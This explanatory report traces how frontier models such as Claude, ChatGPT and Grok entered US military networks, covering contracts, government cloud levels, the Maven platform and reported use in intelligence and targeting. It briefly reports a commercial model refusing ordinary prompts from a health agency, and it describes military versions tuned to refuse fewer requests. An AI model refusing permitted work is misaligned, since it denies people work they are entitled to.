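# Frontier AI Models and Military Use: Where the Boundary Falls

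## What frontier models are and what "dual-use" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most of their users are civilians who want help with writing, programming or office work. Armed forces use the same models, so governments, companies and critics now argue over where civilian use stops and military use starts. The argument depends on a few technical and legal terms, including "dual-use", which has two easily confused meanings.

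"General-purpose" is a legal term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker puts it on the market. Frontier models are the most capable models in that class.

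### How one model comes to do many jobs

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or "weight". Developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, called pretraining, a language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a passage. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

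The result is a "base model", broad but unpolished. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of carefully chosen material. Some fine-tuning makes the model more useful to talk to. People rate its answers, and the training rewards the kinds they prefer. Other fine-tuning gives the model a specialty, such as reading X-rays. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from inside OpenAI, gives a military example in which a model that recognizes objects in general could, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so an army can get a specialized model by adding a small amount to what the civilian market has already spent.

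Engineers call running a finished model "inference". The weights stay fixed, a user supplies a document and an instruction, and the model produces an answer piece by piece. This procedure is the same for any kind of document. A supply contract and an intelligence report both contain names, dates, conditions and claims of varying reliability, and the patterns that let a model summarize one also let it summarize the other, though not necessarily as well. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that such networks fail on tasks outside their training data, and that commercial labs were for this reason already working with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data.

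Most people use a model only as part of a system, which combines the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has run the model GPT-5. The other software may include filters that block harmful requests, tools for accessing the web or databases, and "scaffolding", which lets the model plan a series of steps and operate other programs. A rule about models therefore covers different things from a rule about systems.

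### Targeting, decision support and autonomous weapons

Targeting is the sequence of finding, identifying, choosing, striking and assessing a target, which military texts call the kill chain. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, listing targets and choosing the means, carrying out the attack, and assessing its effect. Suppose a commander wants to slow an enemy's resupply. Staff officers choose a rail bridge and a weapon to use against it, an aircraft strikes, and analysts study photographs to see whether trains still cross. Although the strike happens in the third phase, the decision to bomb the bridge may go back to the first.

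A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a person, who makes the decision. For example, a program might search hours of drone video and flag vehicles that resemble rocket launchers for an analyst to check. The decision may be about a strike, but the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, also mentions decisions about whom to detain and for how long.

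An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example would be a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored profile. This definition follows the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. International forums have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Such a weapon does not need AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

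An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target attacks at once, while a decision-support system's error causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that operators can become passive approvers of whatever the software recommends. When that happens, there is little practical difference between the two kinds of system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further, arguing that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. On that view, a frontier model running in a data center could be part of a weapon.

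American doctrine is moving in the same direction. A June 2026 Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covers a revised targeting manual that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The two meanings of "dual-use"

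The older meaning of "dual-use" comes from export control, the rules on what companies may ship abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines an item as dual-use under US regulations if it has civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists the ten categories of the US control list, which include nuclear items, chemicals, computers, lasers, propulsion systems and space vehicles. The label does not imply wrongdoing, and armies are often legitimate buyers of these items.

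The newer meaning spread with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government ("foundation model" means a large general-purpose model). In this sense, a model is dual-use if it has a dangerous capability, whoever uses it, and the fear is that it might help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The order identified such models by the compute used to train them, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

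The export definition also mentions weapons of mass destruction, so the two senses overlap, but they are not the same. A model that writes excellent maintenance schedules for fighter aircraft is dual-use in the export sense, though it poses none of the dangers the newer sense describes. The newer sense covers a model that can coach an amateur through growing a lethal pathogen, even if no army wants it. Khlaaf and colleagues object that the newer sense has crowded out the older one. They argue that policymakers focused on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction while armed forces were adopting AI for intelligence, surveillance and target acquisition, and that the order's threshold in practice left those military uses outside its reporting rules. The export sense is the relevant one when the Pentagon buys a model to read reports or plan supply runs.

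### How the line works for uranium and chemicals

Uranium is the standard comparison. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. An inspector with a sample and the right instrument can determine whether the material is highly enriched and how far it is from what a bomb needs, but not what a government intends to do with it.

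Even this line is not entirely clear, because the same centrifuges can produce both grades, and a plant that has enriched uranium to 5 percent has already done well over half the work of reaching 90 percent. The machinery is as dual-use as any computer chip, but inspectors can tell the two products apart.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, based partly on how much ordinary industry uses them. Sarin, a nerve agent, has almost no industrial use and is on the strictest schedule. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics, so factories may make it in bulk if they declare it and admit inspectors. But the treaty's ban depends on purpose, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon when someone holds it for an end the treaty forbids, whether or not it is on a schedule.

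National export rules incorporate these lists. The UK government (2025) marks entries on its control list with a letter for the treaty or suppliers' group behind them. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, American licensing officers may give an application a further nuclear, missile or chemical-weapons review if the end use or end user may be involved in proliferation. So although the older technologies have a physical test, governments also consider who will use an item and for what purpose.

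### Can anyone separate civilian from military AI?

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", because both use the same models, training techniques and chips. Civilian and military nuclear programs differ in enrichment, and industrial chemicals differ at least partly from weaponized ones, but in Dasdan's account AI has no comparable difference.

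Hickey gives examples of civilian technology with potential military uses: a medical-diagnosis model could be used for battlefield triage, a customer-service model for intelligence analysis, and climate-research computers for war-planning simulations. Greater capability makes the dual-use problem worse, because strategic awareness and long-term planning are as useful to militaries as to businesses. Hickey contrasts this with Aegis, an American missile-defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles and little else. Because Aegis would have performed poorly against Russian missiles, the United States could credibly present its deployment to Russia as a defense against Iran. A general-purpose model offers no such reassurance. Bowne (2023) also observes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* that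 private industry pays for most AI development and has civilian applications in mind, so military versions usually start out as civilian ones.

Dasdan describes civilian and military AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", but people can describe, inspect and write rules about a deployment context. Dasdan is also asking about treaties between rival states over systems near or beyond human ability, where each side must detect what the other hides. A supplier trying to find out how a customer uses its model has an easier problem, though still a difficult one.

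Hickey divides the technology into parts and rates how well an outside observer could tell civilian from military use of each. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, but their order is instructive.

| Part | How far civilian and military can be told apart | What an observer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Broad principles are common knowledge, details are trade secrets |
| Data | Low | Fine-tuning data reveals more about intent than pretraining data |
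| Compute | Low to medium | Field equipment favors durability and security over speed; data-center chips look alike |
| Software | Medium | The surrounding application and its users |
| Hardware attached to the model | High | Its type, and how its owner tests and deploys it |
| Deployment | Higher the more specialized each side becomes | Partners, rules of access, setting |

A system's components barely help distinguish military from civilian AI, but the way they are put together is a fairly good guide. Khlaaf and colleagues would give data more weight than Hickey does, because they think AI has no distinctive hardware or software and that these systems are set apart by what they learn from. A collection of labeled reconnaissance images, for example, is plainly military. But data also connects commercial models to military use. These models have absorbed personal information about civilians,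 which is useful for surveillance and target lists, and Khlaaf and colleagues know of no method that reliably prevents such use. They suggest that military systems and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial models, which they currently are not.

A system's purpose is easy to state at delivery but can change afterward. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, describes how a system for mapping floods might later support border surveillance, or how software for finding vulnerable people might be used to find suspicious ones. Longo proposes building limits on a system's purpose into its design and governance from the start. The reply to Dasdan therefore still holds. People can distinguish military from civilian AI by its data, integration, deployment and purpose, but no single measurement can settle the question as an enrichment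 test does, and someone has to keep checking how the system is used after the sale.

### Five places for a line

A government can restrict what a model is able to do before anyone uses it. This suits the newer sense of dual-use, since instructions for a pathogen are dangerous whoever has them. It helps little with summarizing, which nobody wants to forbid. Lawmakers mostly prefer to regulate conduct. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They add that the drawback of regulating conduct is that enforcement begins only after harm has occurred.

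The boundary can be drawn by user, as in export licensing, but this is blunt because an army's payroll office and its strike planners belong to the same customer. Drawing it by task would separate them, with maintenance logs on one side and lists of people to attack on the other. Someone must then be able to recognize the task, which is difficult because a request to extract every name and address from a pile of reports could come from a newspaper, a police inquiry or a military targeting cell.

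Contracts turn limits on users and tasks into promises between supplier and buyer. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned how far a supplier may insist on such promises. Deployment covers which network the model runs on, what it connects to, who must approve its output and who can read the logs. A model that drafts letters on an isolated office network has no route to a weapon, but the same weights would have one if they were connected to a drone's camera and flight controls.

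## How a general-purpose model becomes part of a military system

Claude's move from the civilian market onto military networks is the easiest to trace, because Anthropic sued the US government in March 2026 and the case put much of the technical detail on record. Anthropic was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. The judge ruled largely for Anthropic in August, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Contract papers made public in September add the terms on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to adapt their models. The Intercept, an American news site, obtained more than 400 pages of these papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,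 Contracts Reveal*.

### Onto a government cloud

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and American intelligence and defense agencies were using it by 2024. The commercial version did not suit every government user. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work out a fix with its partners and the government.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since an officer cannot paste a classified report into a public website. A cloud company therefore installs the model in data centers that meet government security rules. The Pentagon grades these environments by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and Claude gained authorization for both in June 2025. Levels 6 and 7 cover classified information, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that a new round of AI contracts included both levels.

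According to the District Court, Anthropic only hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor at this stage. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model's security and run their own evaluations, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in service, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Even a small improvement requires training a new model, which has to go through testing again.

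So far the product is as general as before, and only its location has changed. But the supplier can no longer see how customers use it. Anthropic cannot notice misuse of a copy on a Pentagon network and intervene, as a company running a public chatbot can.

Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok model joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026, all at Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil is an office assistant on a secure network, though the Pentagon called it "tailored to warfighter needs". The features the Pentagon listed were chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, for unclassified work on planning, policy,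 logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as an example.

The suppliers on the classified side are more varied. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes agreements in which Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide both models and the computing environment. Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models, whose internal workings a customer can inspect and modify, so the customer doesn't depend on Nvidia even for a new version. Another signatory, the startup Reflection AI, had not released a model when it signed.

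### Versions for the military

The Pentagon has used a separate family of models, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company built these models using direct feedback from national security agencies, which wanted better handling of classified material, stronger command of certain languages and better analysis of cybersecurity data. Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threats, and it has a custom fine-tuned version for classified networks. These details are Anthropic's account in a lawsuit, but the court treated the models' existence as undisputed.

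Claude Gov is still a general-purpose model that can draft a letter or debug a program. It differs from other Claude models because complaints and requests from government customers shaped it.

OpenAI's equivalent is harder to describe. The Washington Times reported in 2025 that the company intended to offer the government custom models for national security. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The task defined mission models as models designed for national security use cases and called for them to seldom refuse requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that this version was a draft and the wording on refusals never took effect. However, the same heading appears in the agreement OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026 for classified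 networks, where all the text beneath it is blacked out. OpenAI evidently took on some task of this kind, but its details are not public.

The Pentagon has also discussed plans for secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cited an *MIT Technology Review* interview with a defense official. The Pentagon would own the data, and only cleared employees could see it. Officials would first test how well the models performed with unclassified material.

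Until then, models in classified settings had read secret documents but had not been trained on them. When a model reads a report to answer a question, the report stays in a database, where an administrator can delete it or limit who opens it. Training a model on the report spreads traces of it through billions of weights, where nobody can reliably find or remove them. A user without the right clearance might later extract them.

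*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Claude to other suppliers, that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that they found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the quarrel with Anthropic and offered no measurements, so his remarks are weak evidence about the models' quality, though better evidence that several companies' models were by then doing classified work that Claude had done.

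### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the four agreements behind these versions on July 14, 2025. The office set a ceiling of $200 million for each company and said the aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself (CDAO, 2025). Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

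OpenAI's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the government appears to have committed only a small fraction of that. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, records $1,999,998 committed at the outset. By the end of March 2026, an amendment had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar. The record would not include money under other contracts.

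The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces, with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Anthropic describes its own agreement more modestly, saying it would work out possible uses with the Pentagon and eventually design a prototype service.

The Intercept reports that under all four agreements, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google was also to advise on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified meetings, and to hold seminars on responsible use. In return, the Pentagon may share its plans, briefings on missions and threats, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases".

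Those datasets could matter more than the briefings because they can serve as benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Suppose the Pentagon gives a company 2,000 intelligence reports together with summaries that good analysts wrote. The company can measure how far its model's summaries fall short of the analysts', look for the kinds of report the model summarizes badly, and collect training material to fix the weakness. It doesn't have to train on the 2,000 reports themselves. Military priorities can therefore shape a model long before anyone trains it on classified data.

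All four Pentagon contracts refer to the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This presumably means that testers try a model, report its failures, and receive a better one. The phrase doesn't limit the improvements to government versions, so a company could also use what it learns from military testing in the models it sells to civilians.

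Engineers and policy experts from the four companies also take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which players talk through a simulated crisis or operation. In related "risk forecasting" sessions, the companies predict the dangers their next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objects that the companies are judging the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have favored speculative dangers that suit their interests. The companies know their unreleased models better than anyone else, so it makes sense to consult them, but not only them.

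Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The terms the site quotes do not fully support that claim. "Autonomous systems" could mean weapons, but it could also mean driverless supply trucks, and OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Goodfriend's description of a close relationship is better supported, because a vendor that receives mission briefings, joins exercises and revises its product in response does much more than sell software licenses.

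Redactions prevent a fuller judgment. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 agreement. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but that may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, the counterparts to OpenAI's agreement.

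OpenAI's February agreement also provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. They may go to "combatant commands", the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East or in a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that these engineers will hold security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Under the arrangement the court described for Claude, by contrast, the supplier hands over a model and sees nothing more. An engineer at a headquarters can see what officers ask the model to do and can also make it better at those tasks. The oversight section, which the government withheld, may specify whether the engineer can object, and to whom.

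### Data and tools

A model on a classified network has no information from yesterday's reports until someone connects it to them. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examines how hard that would be with ordinary commercial services. The two researchers, from Tampere University in Finland, reviewed the tools Microsoft sells on its Azure cloud and asked which military applications a developer could build with them.

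The simplest method is to write a careful prompt, perhaps with a few examples of the desired answer. If the relevant material is too long for a prompt, the developer can use retrieval, which stores the documents in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, search software finds the most relevant passages, the application adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to compose its answer. The model keeps no memory of the exchange, so the application must resend whatever the next answer depends on. Fine-tuning takes more preparation, because someone has to assemble pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Azure then adjusts a small part of the model to fit them, which takes the programmer only a few commands.

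Johansson and Riihonen concluded that many applications needed "very small development effort", especially those that summarize or generate text. They also tested Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. It did worse on questions about surveillance, citing sources that did not contain what it claimed, and it sometimes gave different answers on different days. The study assessed what developers could build, but did not build or test a finished military system. The underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo, is now several generations old, so the findings about its weaknesses are more dated than the description of the assembly work.

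Two of the obstacles they found concern the cloud. Azure checks fine-tuning data for violent content and stops the job if it finds too much, which would be a problem for an army. The researchers thought a military buyer could probably negotiate the filter's removal when buying the service. Dependence on distant data centers was harder to avoid. Prompts reach the service as readable text, a cut undersea cable could interrupt access, and large models needed too much computing power to run on small devices in the field. OpenAI's February agreement keeps that dependence because it allows deployment only on "cloud networks", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

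Tools let the model take actions in addition to answering questions. The surrounding software gives it a list of permitted actions, such as searching a database or running a program, and what the model can do depends on this list. The model writes a request for one of the actions, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next request. An agent is a model that repeats this loop until it finishes a task.

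The Pentagon made agents the goal of its 2025 agreements, but it has not made them available to all staff. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent in September 2026 that the portal had no interface for other software and could not work inside an email inbox, and that "I can't build agents." With a private Claude subscription at home, the same official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Other staff may have had more access. A photograph published with Vincent's article shows the GenAI.mil team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026.

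By this stage, contractors and military programmers have done most of the work of building a specialized application around the model, which is still a general-purpose product.

### Inside Maven, and in front of an officer

The software company Palantir supplies Maven Smart System, the most prominent platform connecting models to military work. It grew out of Project Maven, a pilot with technology companies to sift drone and satellite footage. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that military leaders credit the project with greatly reducing the time it takes to identify and strike targets. By July 2025 the Pentagon was placing commercial language models inside Maven and its other data platforms so that staff could use them within their existing software, which is how Claude reached most of its classified users.

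A platform of this kind connects the parts of the system. It holds the feeds from sensors and intelligence databases, the rules on who may see what, and the steps by which work passes from one person to the next. Much of the system lies in these connections, as events in 2026 showed. After its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon replaced Claude in all its Maven work within months, and Maven kept running with other companies' models. The change was not easy. One official had predicted that disentangling Claude would be an enormous nuisance, and the department gave itself 180 days to finish. Still, a part that engineers can replace while the system stays in use is a component, much as a commercial engine is a component of an army truck.

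The comparison is imperfect because replacing the model can change the advice. Two models given the same documents may pick out different facts or express different degrees of confidence. An officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to learn this again for its replacement.

That officer supplies the last thing the system needs, authority, which is why the Pentagon can describe Maven's language models as decision support. The value of the officer's approval depends on whether they can check the output. An officer can check a one-page summary against a five-page report in a few minutes, but nobody can do the same for a ranking that draws on 10,000 reports.

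### From summarizer to target list

An army might buy a model to shorten its field reports, and each unit that uses it might then ask for one more feature. In 2025, Azure already offered several parts of such a system as standard services, including summaries, document search and software that identifies people, places, objects and dates in text.

| What someone adds | Who adds it | What the user now gets |
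|---|---|---|
| An instruction to shorten a report | Any user | A summary |
| A form with boxes for place, time, vehicle and unit | A programmer | One line in a table for each report |
| An index of all earlier reports | A contractor, with the army's data | Answers that draw on thousands of reports |
| Access to maps, drone imagery and a list of protected sites | The platform company | A file on each location |
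| The commander's description of what to attack | Targeting staff | A ranked list of proposed targets |
| Approval | An officer | An order to strike, or a rejection |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so an inspector who examined only the model would find no difference. If the summarizer becomes a targeting system at a particular moment, it is when the staff enter the commander's description, which may be a paragraph of plain English.

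Mistakes also change as information moves through the system. For example, a farmer might report seeing rocket launchers leave a brickworks on Tuesday. A person reading a summary would learn that the launchers had left, but the form has a field for location and none for departure, so the table lists only the launchers, the brickworks and Tuesday. On Thursday another unit repeats the farmer's story in its own report, and the search finds two entries that seem to confirm each other. The site moves up the list, and the officer sees a location with two sources and recent activity.

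Errors can accumulate even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of four steps were right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 81 percent of entries would be free of mistakes. Real errors are seldom independent, and some will cancel out or be caught by an analyst. Designers can help by linking every entry to the original report, marking reports that repeat one another, and requiring the officer to open the sources before approving a strike. The contractor and the Pentagon make these choices, and the company that trained the model may never learn what they chose.

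## What armed forces are known to use the models for

Armed forces use frontier models most openly for paperwork, and there is less public evidence for uses closer to a strike. The table below lists uses in order, from office work to the control of weapons. "Confirmed" means a named official or the supplier has acknowledged the use. "Reported" means journalists learned of it from unnamed sources, and "planned" means it appears only in official goals or competitions.

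| Use | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafting reports and job descriptions | Confirmed |
| Logistics | Managing supply chains, tracking supplies | Confirmed as a purpose; wartime use reported |
| Intelligence analysis | Summarizing classified documents | Confirmed in general; details reported |
| Cyber operations | Helping people who defend computer networks | Defensive work confirmed; attacks unconfirmed |
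| Planning | Simulating battles, proposing courses of action | Reported; wider use planned |
| Target identification | Pointing out sites for officers to consider | Reported; a senior official's account conflicts |
| Weapon control | Turning spoken orders into commands for drones | Planned |

### Office work and logistics

The confirmed office work is done through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon portal that has offered Gemini since December 2025 and ChatGPT and Grok since August 2026. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying that some people use it to write job descriptions. Others load source papers and have it draft the yearly reports they owe Congress. He said this takes five hours instead of 200, but gave no measurements to support the claim.

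The portal grew quickly. Michael put the number of AI users at the Pentagon in December at only 80,000. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that GenAI.mil passed a million users within about two months. By the end of August it had 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about three million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*. The growth reflected official pressure as well as demand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily, and a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers so suddenly that one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it.

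Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which is almost certainly too high. The CDAO announced at about the same time that 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once and had written tens of millions of prompts in six months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 60 per person, or two or three a week. The office also counted hundreds of thousands of "agents", but many of these may be chatbots with saved instructions.

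The Pentagon's August announcement lists supply-chain management as a use for Grok, along with market research for purchasing staff. The Washington Post reported in March that the system containing Claude tracked logistics for the military, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. That system is Maven, which holds records of fuel and munitions alongside tools for planning strikes.

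### Intelligence, Venezuela and cyber operations

Anthropic has confirmed that the Pentagon uses Claude for intelligence work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes the company's spokesperson on "a wide variety of intelligence-related use cases" across the government. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarizes relevant documents and that Maven draws on the results.

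CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a second task, finding patterns in what image-recognition software detects. Its source is Sean Batir, who until 2025 was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The software produces thousands of detections, such as a truck at a certain place and time. A language model can look through them all and might notice, for example, that fuel trucks reach the same hangar every night before aircraft leave. Batir also said that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, which is much harder to check than a count of trucks.

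The first combat operation publicly linked to Claude was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Axios reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. An unnamed senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. According to the official, the executive asked in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters.

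The official was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions at the time and so had a reason to portray the company as meddlesome. That is a good reason to doubt the story about the executive's question, but little reason to doubt that Claude played some part. Claude's exact role is unknown. Using Claude in the operation could mean anything from summarizing reports on Maduro's habits weeks beforehand to following his movements during the raid.

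The confirmed work in cyber operations is defensive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions a collaboration with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to help people who defend networks. Valinsky notes in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Congress gave the Pentagon money for AI and for offensive cyber operations in 2025. This funding does not show that any unit has used a frontier model to break into an adversary's computers.

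### Planning and the seven Pace-Setting Projects

The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The phrase could describe anything from a chatbot answering "what if" questions to a model playing one side in a war game. Michael has spoken publicly about a narrower kind of planning, in which AI takes a target that someone else has chosen and works out when to strike it, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. But he described what AI "could do", which doesn't confirm that the military uses it this way.

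Palantir demonstrated a more ambitious version in 2023, in which an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions and receives several proposed courses of action. CSIS notes that the demonstration depicted future capabilities. In March 2026, Albergotti's sources still thought language models could not take over most of an operation's planning, though they said Palantir expected the models' role to grow.

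Official plans go further. The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. The memorandum describes each project in only a line or two, and just one description refers directly to leading AI models.

| Project | Stated purpose | Does it imply frontier models? |
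|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Not necessarily |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the kill chain | Very likely |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better AI-enabled simulations | Possibly |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Possibly |
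| Project Grant | Replacing static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Too vague to tell |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million staff, at all classification levels | Yes, explicitly |
| Enterprise Agents | Methods for building and deploying agents in office work | Very likely |

The two agent projects rank high because an agent normally runs on a language model, while a drone swarm or a simulation can run on much smaller software. The memorandum also requires the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, which makes sense only if the Pentagon expects to depend on commercial frontier models generally.

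Agent Network matters most for the boundary between civilian and military use because one project covers both planning and "kill chain execution". GenAI.mil has not yet reached its stated goal. ChatGPT and Grok, added in August, cover only unclassified work.

### Target identification in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6, according to Manson and Chang's *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (2026). CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

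Maven finds targets mostly without a language model. The platform gathers feeds from satellites, drones, radar and other sources (179 of them at Central Command in 2024), and image-recognition models draw a box around each potential target. A user selects a box, and a ranking algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles according to distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. The image recognition has been unreliable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the war by at least a year, and the software has probably improved since.

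Accounts of what Claude added disagree:

- The Wall Street Journal's list of Central Command's uses for Claude included "target identification".
- Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system, with Claude embedded in it, helped provide real-time targeting and put targets in order of priority, as The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relates.
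- The Jerusalem Post went furthest, writing that Claude suggested hundreds of targets and supplied precise coordinates.
- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
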